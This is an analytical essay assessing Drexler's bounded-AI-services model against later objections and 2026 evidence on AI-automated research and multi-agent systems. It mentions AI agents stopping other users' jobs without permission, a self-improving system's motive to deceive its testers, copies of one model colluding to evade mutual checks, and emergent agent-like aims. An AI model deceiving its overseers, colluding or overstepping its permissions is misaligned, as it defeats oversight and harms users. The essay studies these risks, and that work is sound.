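The tax reader in the example can't retrain itself, and Drexler wanted this separation between developer and product in nearly every service, partly for efficiency. A program that reads forms doesn't need the machinery that designs and trains programs. Developers can also use far more computing to create a service than would be practical each time it runs. If creating the reader takes 10,000 hours of computing, that comes to about seven seconds for each of the five million forms it reads over ten years.

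The separation also helps with testing because the reader stays fixed and several independent services, none with a stake in its passing, can look for faults in it. In a self-improving agent, by contrast, a single system with one set of goals both designs improvements and judges them, and it may have a reason to deceive its testers.

But separating the two doesn't limit what people ask the developer to make. As with plans, a task that takes a few days can produce something that runs for years, including an agent. Drexler acknowledged that services capable of building advanced AI would make it easier to build a dangerous general agent.

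### Whether the generality has only moved

A service that can respond to almost any request has to understand almost any subject, from tax forms to ventilator alarms, and recognise what the client forgot to mention. This looks very much like the general intelligence that the services model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Drexler could accept most of this. He claimed only that generality need not belong to an agent, not that it would disappear. He described the general capacity to create services as something many services supply together, some by interpreting requests and others by designing, training or testing. The testing service needs little knowledge of ventilators if somebody gives it good test cases. The service that interprets requests needs far more knowledge, probably nearly as much as a general agent would. But a translation system also needs a great deal of knowledge, and it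 stops after each job. The objection establishes that at least one service must have very broad knowledge, but not that this service must have open-ended goals.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, raised a harder problem in 2019. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services also need similar faculties, Ngo argued, combining them in one system would probably be more efficient. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would be the sort of general AI that safety researchers usually worry about, rather than a service.

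The reply within Drexler's framework is that learning is a capability like any other, and each use of it can be a bounded job. A system could spend ten minutes learning to read tax forms, return a working program that reads them, and stop. Learning faster doesn't give the system a goal that lasts beyond those ten minutes.

The reply is right about goals, but it doesn't address a practical problem. Quick learning makes services easier to create, which also makes it easier to skip the steps that keep them bounded. In the tax office example, the slow process gave people several chances to set limits and check the result. A current language model can read a handwritten form as soon as someone uploads a picture and types a sentence of instructions. In that case, nobody has designed a reader with restricted permissions, run it on 2,000 test forms or tried to trick it. The model may still do only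 this task and then stop, but the client is relying on whatever limits the general model already has.

### What foundation models changed

Many readers understood Drexler's report to mean that developers would train a new system from scratch for each job, starting with the jobs that are cheapest to automate. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this view left out foundation models. Training from scratch made sense when it was cheap, as it mostly was in 2018, but not once adequate performance required an enormous training run. Barnett still agreed with much of the services model and thought it should be updated rather than replaced.

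Barnett illustrated this with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a system from scratch for any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Training a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Training each system from scratch | One general model plus adaptations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
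| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for ten, the general model saves almost $9 trillion. Automation spreads slowly with separate systems, from the most profitable tasks to the least, because every new task requires another trillion dollars. A general model can't automate anything until somebody has spent $999 billion, but each task after that costs a thousandth as much as it would with a separate system. Barnett therefore expected automation to arrive more suddenly, though not all at once, because models become more general gradually.

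How sudden the change would be depends on the price of adapting a system to each task. If each adaptation cost $500 billion, ten tasks would cost about $6 trillion, which is still cheaper than building separate systems, but companies would again have to automate one task at a time. Real tasks vary a lot in how much adaptation they require. A language model needs little to summarise letters, but it needs a body and a great deal of further training to stack boxes.

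Barnett's correction makes it more plausible that a missing service can be made on demand, since adaptation is quick and cheap. It also means that everyone else's services depend on the few companies that can afford to train the best general models. Barnett thought specialised services would still exist, because a smaller model costs less to run. Looking back in the same year, Drexler accepted that language models were very different from anything in his report, in which he had envisaged specialised systems providing specialised services. He thought the report's general account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted well, because a general model can be adapted to focused roles. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

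### Shared ancestry and independent checks

When most services are derived from a few models, they can inherit the same faults. This weakens one of the main safeguards in Drexler's account, in which independent services criticise and test each other's work.

Suppose a reviewing service misses 10% of the serious faults in new designs. Three reviewers that each miss 10% independently would all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. But suppose all three are adapted from one model, and half of the faults each one misses are of a kind that model can't recognise. Those faults, 5% of the total, would get past all three, and adding more reviewers adapted from the same model wouldn't catch them. A client who assumed the reviewers' mistakes were independent would expect one serious fault in a thousand to get through, but the actual rate would be about one in twenty.

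Developers can reduce the problem by using models from different companies, or ordinary software for checks that don't need a language model. They can also look for faults in the original model, where one repair may help every service built from it. Barnett saw this as a possible safety benefit of having so few base models, one that might roughly offset the danger of inherited faults. The benefit depends on somebody finding the faults, and reviewers that share them are the least likely to find them.

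### Who builds AI in 2026

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work that Drexler expected AI to take over. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company counted the lines it could attribute to Claude, which probably understates Claude's share because the attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. By September the share of contributions was above 90%, according to the company's amended filing to sell shares, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 covered in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

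These figures measure who typed the code, not how much faster the research goes. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. 金融界 reported that, according to the filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the best model as they would have without AI. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

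Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models. As Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude at least collaborates on about 90% of the work, which means it does large parts under close direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

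Outsiders have had trouble checking what such numbers mean. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. It found that the company's evidence was not enough by itself to show that the risk was very low, although other evidence led it to agree. It recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options. METR later got much deeper access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations had this evidence but were very unsure how to interpret it.

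### Research with a fixed goal and a fixed score

Claude is strongest where people have already defined the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by anything like 52 times.

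AlphaEvolve, a research tool that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is built around this kind of task. It starts with a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, the scoring program runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. Other developers have since built similar systems, including OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve.

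AlphaEvolve is close to what Drexler described. People choose the problem and the score, and it returns a program. It helps train the models it runs on but does not rewrite itself. However, it needs a score that a computer can calculate, and much of research has none; for example, no program can reliably score whether a question is worth asking.

*When AI builds itself* describes a more open-ended experiment, in which agents running on Claude investigated whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not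 carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Claude's judgement about what to do next is improving but still uneven. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done. A Claude judge that could see how each session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

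### How Drexler's expectations have held up

Drexler expected AI to take over research one task at a time, as part of ordinary development, while people moved from technical work to describing tasks and judging results. Anthropic's account of its own engineers closely matches this. Drexler also expected recursive improvement without any system rewriting itself, and that is roughly what has happened so far. Claude helps build the next Claude, but developers train, test and release each version separately.

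Specialised research tools play a smaller part than Drexler expected. At Anthropic, one family of general models writes the code, reviews it and rates how much of the research AI is leading. The model doing the development and the model being developed are separate versions with separate roles, but they are no longer different kinds of system. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot site. These checks are therefore useful, but they are not independent in the way Drexler wanted.

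The evidence is mixed for Drexler's view that oversight need not slow research. As Claude wrote more code, Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes two to review it. If Claude writes it in half an hour and the review still takes two hours, the whole job is four times faster. Without the human review, it would be 20 times faster. In Drexler's terms, a person who must approve every change is participating, and he thought companies could do basic research without that participation. It is hard to judge from the public record whether guidance and monitoring alone would be enough. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a workshop where experts could not agree on how likely it is that AI research will become highly automated and speed up dramatically.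 They did consider it possible, and thought that it could produce systems that pose extreme risks.

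## Combining many services into one general system

Even a collection of services that can fill its own gaps needs a way to send each job to the right service, and most large jobs need several services at once. Drexler took human organisations as his model. Running a chemical plant requires people who know chemistry, finance, machinery and customers, but their coordinator needs only a little of what each of them knows. He saw little benefit in merging their daily work, even for a machine without human limits on learning.

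### Services as tiles

Drexler pictured every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of this space, as a tile covers part of a floor. The more general the service, the larger the area it covers. Gaps are tasks for which nobody has built a service yet.

He suggested that developers could also use this picture as a working design. Neural networks already learn to represent words, images and products as vectors (lists of numbers), giving similar things similar vectors. A system could learn vectors for tasks and services in the same way, then send each task to the service with the closest vector. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the system scales both vectors to a length of 1, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and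 about 0 for unrelated ones.

In the following example, four numbers represent how much a job involves text, images, figures and sound. Real vectors can have thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

| Service | Vector | Similarity to "translate this photographed menu" (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | Similarity to "detect a failing pump by its sound" (0, 0, 0.28, 0.96) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
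| Text translator | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Sign reader | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Sales forecaster | (0.28, 0, 0.96, 0) | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The menu goes to the sign reader, which scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.96. If the system requires a score of at least 0.7, no service qualifies for the pump, so that request goes to a slower service that builds the missing one. The first hospital to ask waits for its pump detector, but later ones get it immediately. Drexler imagined these service-building services as a second layer of larger tiles under the first, with an even broader and more resource-intensive layer of research services below that.

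Drexler cited a 2017 method, used by Alibaba to recommend products, that could find the 100 nearest vectors out of more than ten million within milliseconds. It is harder to ensure that the nearest vectors belong to the services that will perform best. If the vectors describe only the subject of the work, a sign reader that gets allergens wrong will have the same vector as a reliable one. Drexler wanted developers to train the vectors so that distance predicts how well a service will perform, but this requires performance records, which don't exist for new kinds of task.

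Finding the closest service also isn't enough when a job needs several. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes how a group of AI agents could write a financial report. One agent, the orchestrator, splits up the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. It uses a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income from them, and a fourth to calculate trends. Then it writes the summary.

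### What each extra step costs

If the report takes 20 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). With 100 steps, all of them succeed about 13% of the time. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the service then corrects them, each step fails only 0.2% of the time, and all 20 steps succeed about 96% of the time.

More accurate services also help. At 98% accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake, and at 99% it can complete about 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about language models, but also reports that their accuracy at each step falls as a job goes on. One reason is that models make more mistakes when their input includes their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it. This favors dividing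 the work, since a service that receives only its own step isn't given a long record of earlier errors.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme. Their system completed a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The system asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, for one move at a time, in separate calls that included only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, it repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong.

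If a wrong answer competes with the right one at each step, the chance of getting every step right is

P = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s)

Here p is the chance that a single answer is right, k is the lead in votes an answer needs to win, and s is the number of steps. With p at 98%, a lead of three votes gets a 20-step job right more than 99.9% of the time. A million-step job would almost certainly fail with that lead, but would succeed 99.6% of the time with a lead of five. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a long job reliable takes fairly few extra votes per step.

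Most work is less suited to this method than the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and every move had one correct answer, so the system could count matching votes. The errors also had to be largely independent, and in two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. If every agent working on the financial report misunderstands the same footnote, the vote will select the wrong reading.

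### Jobs that do not divide

Ngo objected that many complex tasks don't split easily into parts, and gave writing the critique as an example. It depended on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing during the writing. Ngo couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepted that an AI system could have modules, but doubted that modules with roles people had specified, or could even understand, would perform as well as systems trained as a whole.

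*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the task affects whether teams of agents outperform single agents. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and computing budgets. In financial analysis, single agents averaged 34.9% and teams with an orchestrator averaged 63.1%. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, single agents averaged 56.8%, teams with an orchestrator 28.2%, and teams whose members worked separately 17.0%.

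The records of the runs show why the results differed. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the stock, which every agent could already see, and the third to do the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages. Financial research, by contrast, has parts that agents can do at the same time, such as reading different filings.

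Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figure may not hold for newer ones. But if the pattern holds, fewer jobs will benefit from a team as single models improve. Ngo was therefore right about work in which each step depends closely on the last, while Drexler's picture fits work that can be split into separate parts.

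### Dividing the orchestrator

Ngo next objected that an orchestrator, the system that combines the services, would need a broad understanding of the world to combine them well for new jobs. It would probably also need very long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own as well, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, as in translation. The long episodes are a bigger problem. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the orchestrator could itself consist of bounded services, and Shah agreed that this was right.

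*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026) describes such a division. Several systems propose competing plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans with advice from AI, specialised systems carry out the parts with fixed budgets and authority, and other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler's model is again the human institution, which can send a spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody who works on the spacecraft understands all of it.

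Suppose a company takes six months to launch a product. A planning service spends an hour writing the plan and stops. Every morning, a scheduling service reads the plan and the previous day's results from a shared file, assigns the day's work and stops. No run lasts longer than an hour, but the shared file lets the services follow a single plan for six months.

The way developers score a service determines whether it has a reason to plan six months ahead. If they score each morning's schedule on its own merits, the scheduler gains nothing by making today's schedule worse for a later advantage. If they score it on sales after the launch, all 180 runs amount to one long episode. Dividing the orchestrator therefore makes it safer only if developers also score each schedule separately, which requires someone who can recognise a good schedule before the sales figures arrive.

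Ngo described a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. In the Towers of Hanoi result, weak parts produced a strong whole, but they used a strategy that people had already worked out. When no one has worked out a strategy, at least one component has to be able to devise one, and that component is the hardest to make safe.

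### Whether the whole can be an agent

Safety researchers had often assumed that a system made up of rational agents would itself behave like one agent. An agent is rational here if its choices are consistent enough to count as maximising some score, which economists call a utility function. Drexler pointed out that this definition is easy to satisfy, since even a system that never does anything qualifies. He also argued that a group need not maximise a utility function just because each of its members does.

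A standard example from voting theory shows how this can happen. Three planning services rank plans A, B and C, and the group chooses between any two plans by majority vote.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service's own preferences are consistent, but no score could put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the group isn't maximising anything. Drexler added that a client can choose between a service and its competitor, which isn't possible with a single agent. He argued that services that compete and criticise each other are useful to the client because they don't cooperate.

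This proves that a collection doesn't have to be an agent, but a particular collection may still be one. If the three services appoint a chair who makes the final decision, the group becomes as consistent as the chair. Drexler accepted that people could combine services into a full general agent. He also worried that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally, based on the example of evolution, which had produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors.

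An online shop could go through a similar process. It uses one service to set prices and another to write advertisements, and each run lasts a day. Every week, a simple program keeps the versions that made the most money and replaces the rest with variations on them. Neither service has goals that extend beyond its day's run. After a year of this selection, though, the shop as a whole will tend to do whatever raises profit, even if that means running misleading advertisements. Because it adapts in this way, the shop would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, even if neither service did.

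Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first arrive in a similarly unplanned way. They define AGI as AI able to do any task that people routinely can. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, agents with different skills and tools delegate to each other or buy each other's help, until the network is fully general even though no single agent is. They cite Drexler's model as a forerunner but draw a more worrying conclusion from it. They compare groups of agents to corporations, which can have different aims from their members.

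Such a network might become general gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. The change might go unnoticed, because tests of individual agents would show nothing unusual. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay in close contact. They would count a network that includes people as a weaker form of patchwork AGI, as long as the network sets the objectives and uses people only for narrow or physical tasks.

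The hypothesis is a reasonable warning, though the paper offers no example of a network that has developed aims of its own. The argument relies heavily on a comparison with corporations, which are coherent largely because people have given them boards, budgets and legal duties. A loose network of agents has none of these unless somebody provides them. Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in networks, because overseers can record, charge for or stop the messages and payments that agents have to exchange. The reasoning inside a single large model is much harder to inspect. They propose keeping agent markets separate from the open internet, tying each agent's identity to a legal owner and halting activity automatically when it rises suspiciously fast.

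### Teams that are less careful than one agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a more ordinary problem, which is that no agent takes responsibility for the whole job when several share it. They gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the job among eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

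The agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so a program that met the first goal had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

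With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's programs caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. In a second job, a news recommender, the goal of avoiding misinformation conflicted with the goal of attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

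Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run to find out why. On the sepsis job, the Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. They also discovered harmful results less often and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. On average across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for the single agent than for the team. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The same behaviours appeared in the recommender job but explained much less of the gap.

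Researchers who study people call this diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander leaves it to the others to call an ambulance. This is a serious problem for the services model because a bounded service is supposed to keep to its own part of the job. The coders mostly kept to theirs, and their teams produced programs that missed more sick patients. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of how human organisations fail, a useful contrast to Drexler's Moon flights.

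Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back into the range of single agents. It also nearly closed the gap in the recommender job, except with Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points behind. The remedy works partly by making one agent responsible for everything, which restores some of the broad scope that dividing the job had removed.

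### Separate agents for separate people

The nine agents in that study worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar. It compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that handled everyone's requests. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could communicate with each other.

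| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for releasing software | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

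The causes varied. When agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. In groups of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted, but only 10% did in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group bookings, the agent placing the order nearly always had the special request in its inbox, but had seen it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time.

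Each problem needed its own solution. Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, and 73% of the Opus 5 bookings that had previously failed then succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again. At the clinic, they told agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, and to act on information from other callers. The Opus 5 teams then scored 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%. Teams therefore do not necessarily do worse, but designers have to find out how each team fails. Drexler's point about useful rivalry also needs a limit, because competition helps a client who is comparing two plans but can waste a budget that the competitors share.

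### Many roles, often one model

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) says that compound systems, made of several components, "have become dominant" and that orchestration has become central. For the first claim, it cites a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI researchers and two of Drexler's own essays. These are weak support for a claim about 2026, but other evidence also supports it. Paliskara and colleagues note that coding tools now come with teams of agents that share a task list, and that a large number of agents produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, describes having several agents read thousands of research papers while he hiked. He planned to add "lieutenant agents" that would assign work overnight.

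The components are often less varied than in the tile picture. All nine members of Srinivasan's teams were copies of one general model and differed only in their instructions, tools and permissions. An orchestrator in such a system assigns roles to copies, whereas Drexler's 2019 design involved searching for the nearest specialist. Dividing work among copies may not add much ability. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that a single agent often does as well as a team of identical ones. Tomašev and colleagues, however, expect cost to favour specialists, because few jobs justify the price of the most advanced model.

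Copies of the same model can also interfere with each other by making the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests well to complete eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The total number of requests for the main option was almost the same in both cases. The different numbers helped because they gave otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice every time regardless of the numbers.

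The same similarity weakens Drexler's defence against collusion, where services cooperate towards an improper goal. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on opposing roles, diverse training and limited communication to prevent this. Copies of one model can still have opposing roles and few channels between them, but they don't have diverse training. Tomašev and colleagues list copying as an advantage for groups of agents, since copies are less likely to work against each other. That helps a team of coders, but it is a drawback when one copy is supposed to catch another's misconduct.

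A sympathetic guide to these essays, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, explains that Drexler is describing what people could build, without quite predicting or prescribing what they will build. It lists several questions he says little about, including when people would want agents anyway. Clark finds much of Drexler's argument sensible, but expects to have agents "guided by some ever higher level impression of my personality and goals". An orchestrator with that instruction could assign only bounded tasks while its own task remained unbounded.

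## Whether general agents displace bounded services

Clark wants an agent that acts on a general impression of its owner's goals, and the future of bounded services depends partly on how many other buyers want the same. In 2019 Drexler argued that general agents offer "no compelling value". People pay for what an AI system does, he reasoned, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and none of these jobs needs every ability. When new jobs require new abilities, services that create services can provide them. He expected curiosity and old ambitions to tempt people into building general agents anyway, but he thought the stronger forces, military and economic competition, did not require such agents.

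He also thought services would be easier to test. A developer can test a vision component separately, reuse it in ten products and compare it with a competitor's.

The claim is partly true by definition. Drexler counted coordination as one more service, and said that a complete collection would include a service that lets clients use all the others seamlessly. A general agent could hardly offer anything outside such a collection. It is still an open question whether a general agent or a collection of services gives better results for the money.

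### The price of specialists

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) bases its argument on the computation needed to train a model. This is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters times the amount of training text, and developers usually increase both together. A model ten times as large therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation to train.

| Size of each model (parameters) | Models for the same training budget | Total parameters |
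| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 billion | 1 | 500 billion |
| 50 billion | 100 | 5 trillion |
| 5 billion | 10,000 | 50 trillion |

Small models are also cheaper to run, and Drexler estimates that they do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar as large ones. He expects large models to become orchestrators that delegate detailed work to small ones.

These figures cover only computation. Somebody also has to assemble 10,000 sets of training examples and judge the results, and cardiologists seldom know how to train models. Drexler acknowledged that this had made one general model the easiest option so far, but expected AI assistants to guide the cardiologists through the process. The table also overstates the small models' combined knowledge, because each of the 10,000 has to learn the same grammar and basic facts.

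### How choosing actions improves a system

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system that can choose actions will outperform one that only answers questions, even at answering questions.

One reason general agents might displace bounded services is that a system learns faster when it picks its own examples. Suppose a pump fails above some pressure between 0 and 1,000 units, and a system has to find that pressure to within one unit. If it is given results from tests at random pressures, it will need about a thousand of them. If it chooses the pressures, it can test at 500, then at 250 or 750 depending on whether the pump failed, and keep halving the range, so ten tests are enough. In the theoretical result that Gwern cites, if ε is the allowed error, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε for a system that is given its examples,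 but only to log(1/ε) for one that chooses them.

Some useful data don't exist until a system acts. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It surpassed them only after playing against itself, which produced positions that had never come up in the human games. Random robot-arm movements would include almost no successful grips to learn from, but a robot that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve. A system can also choose to spend more computing time on the hard parts of a problem.

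Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out price and safety.

Gwern's essay was right about performance. Leading models now decide how long to reason, and many search the web and run code before they answer. But Gwern counts almost any choice as an action, including which words of a sentence to concentrate on, and most such choices fit inside a bounded job. The pump tester stops after ten tests, and AlphaGo stops at the end of the game. The argument is therefore strong against tools that can only answer, but much weaker against Drexler's services, which may be agents as long as their work has limits. It would の count against services too only with evidence that the gains continue as the limits are removed, for example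 that a system would test pumps better if it also ran the pump company.

### Designed parts and whole-system training

Shah's objection concerns how developers build a system. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had greatly improved performance by replacing chains of separately designed components with end-to-end training, in which a single network learns to go from the raw input to the final result. Robotics seemed to be going the same way. Shah expected collections of services to come first, because they need less computation, and integrated systems to overtake them at most tasks later.

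A system made of separately designed parts can lose information between them. Suppose a self-driving car has one component that lists nearby objects and another that plans the car's movements. The list includes a pedestrian two metres from the kerb, but not the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, because no engineer thought to include it. The planner therefore can't take the phone into account. If developers train the two components together, training on a late braking decision also adjusts the vision component, which can learn to pass on whatever helps with braking.

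Drexler replied that end-to-end training suits a single path from input to result, whereas general ability involves many. He thought it implausible that developers would get both witty conversation and skilful driving by training one undifferentiated system. He also argued that separate components can learn things that one job seldom teaches. For example, children rarely chase balls into roads, so a system that has learned only from driving may not expect it. A component that models people in general could learn this behaviour from playgrounds, where children often chase balls.

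Drexler and Shah continued the argument by email. Drexler said that subjects such as ancient Greek and particle physics have few direct connections, so merging them would gain little. Shah suspected that they only seem unconnected because human minds are limited, and pointed out that academics who work across fields often make large contributions by moving ideas between them. But Shah agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

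Foundation models have since shown that Shah was right about part of this dispute. One general model can now hold a conversation, write software and translate, and its training text covers children in playgrounds as well as traffic. However, Shah treated whether systems will be integrated and whether they will pursue long-term goals as separate questions, and thought it reasonable to expect that integrated systems would still specialise in bounded tasks. The success of integrated models therefore doesn't show that open-ended agents will replace services. Integration does make oversight harder, because there are fewer places inside the system where people can check what one part passes to another.

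### When people add delay and no quality

Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on the way another system carries it out. The company can then join the two systems, and may give the combined system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

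A person in the process can slow a company down. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which implies that the slowest step limits how much a company gains by speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, even an instantaneous program can only double the speed.

A person can also lower quality, as happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including mouse slips.

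Drexler replies that speed matters for tactics and quality for strategy. A leader in a hurry can still choose by instinct from the options an AI system suggests. A strategy that people have taken years to write can include very fast responses, as US plans for nuclear war do. Leaders who gave up the final choice would therefore gain little and take a growing risk that the system's choices differ from what they want. Shah imagined executives using AI as drivers use Google Maps, nearly always following it but checking that it doesn't send them down a closed road.

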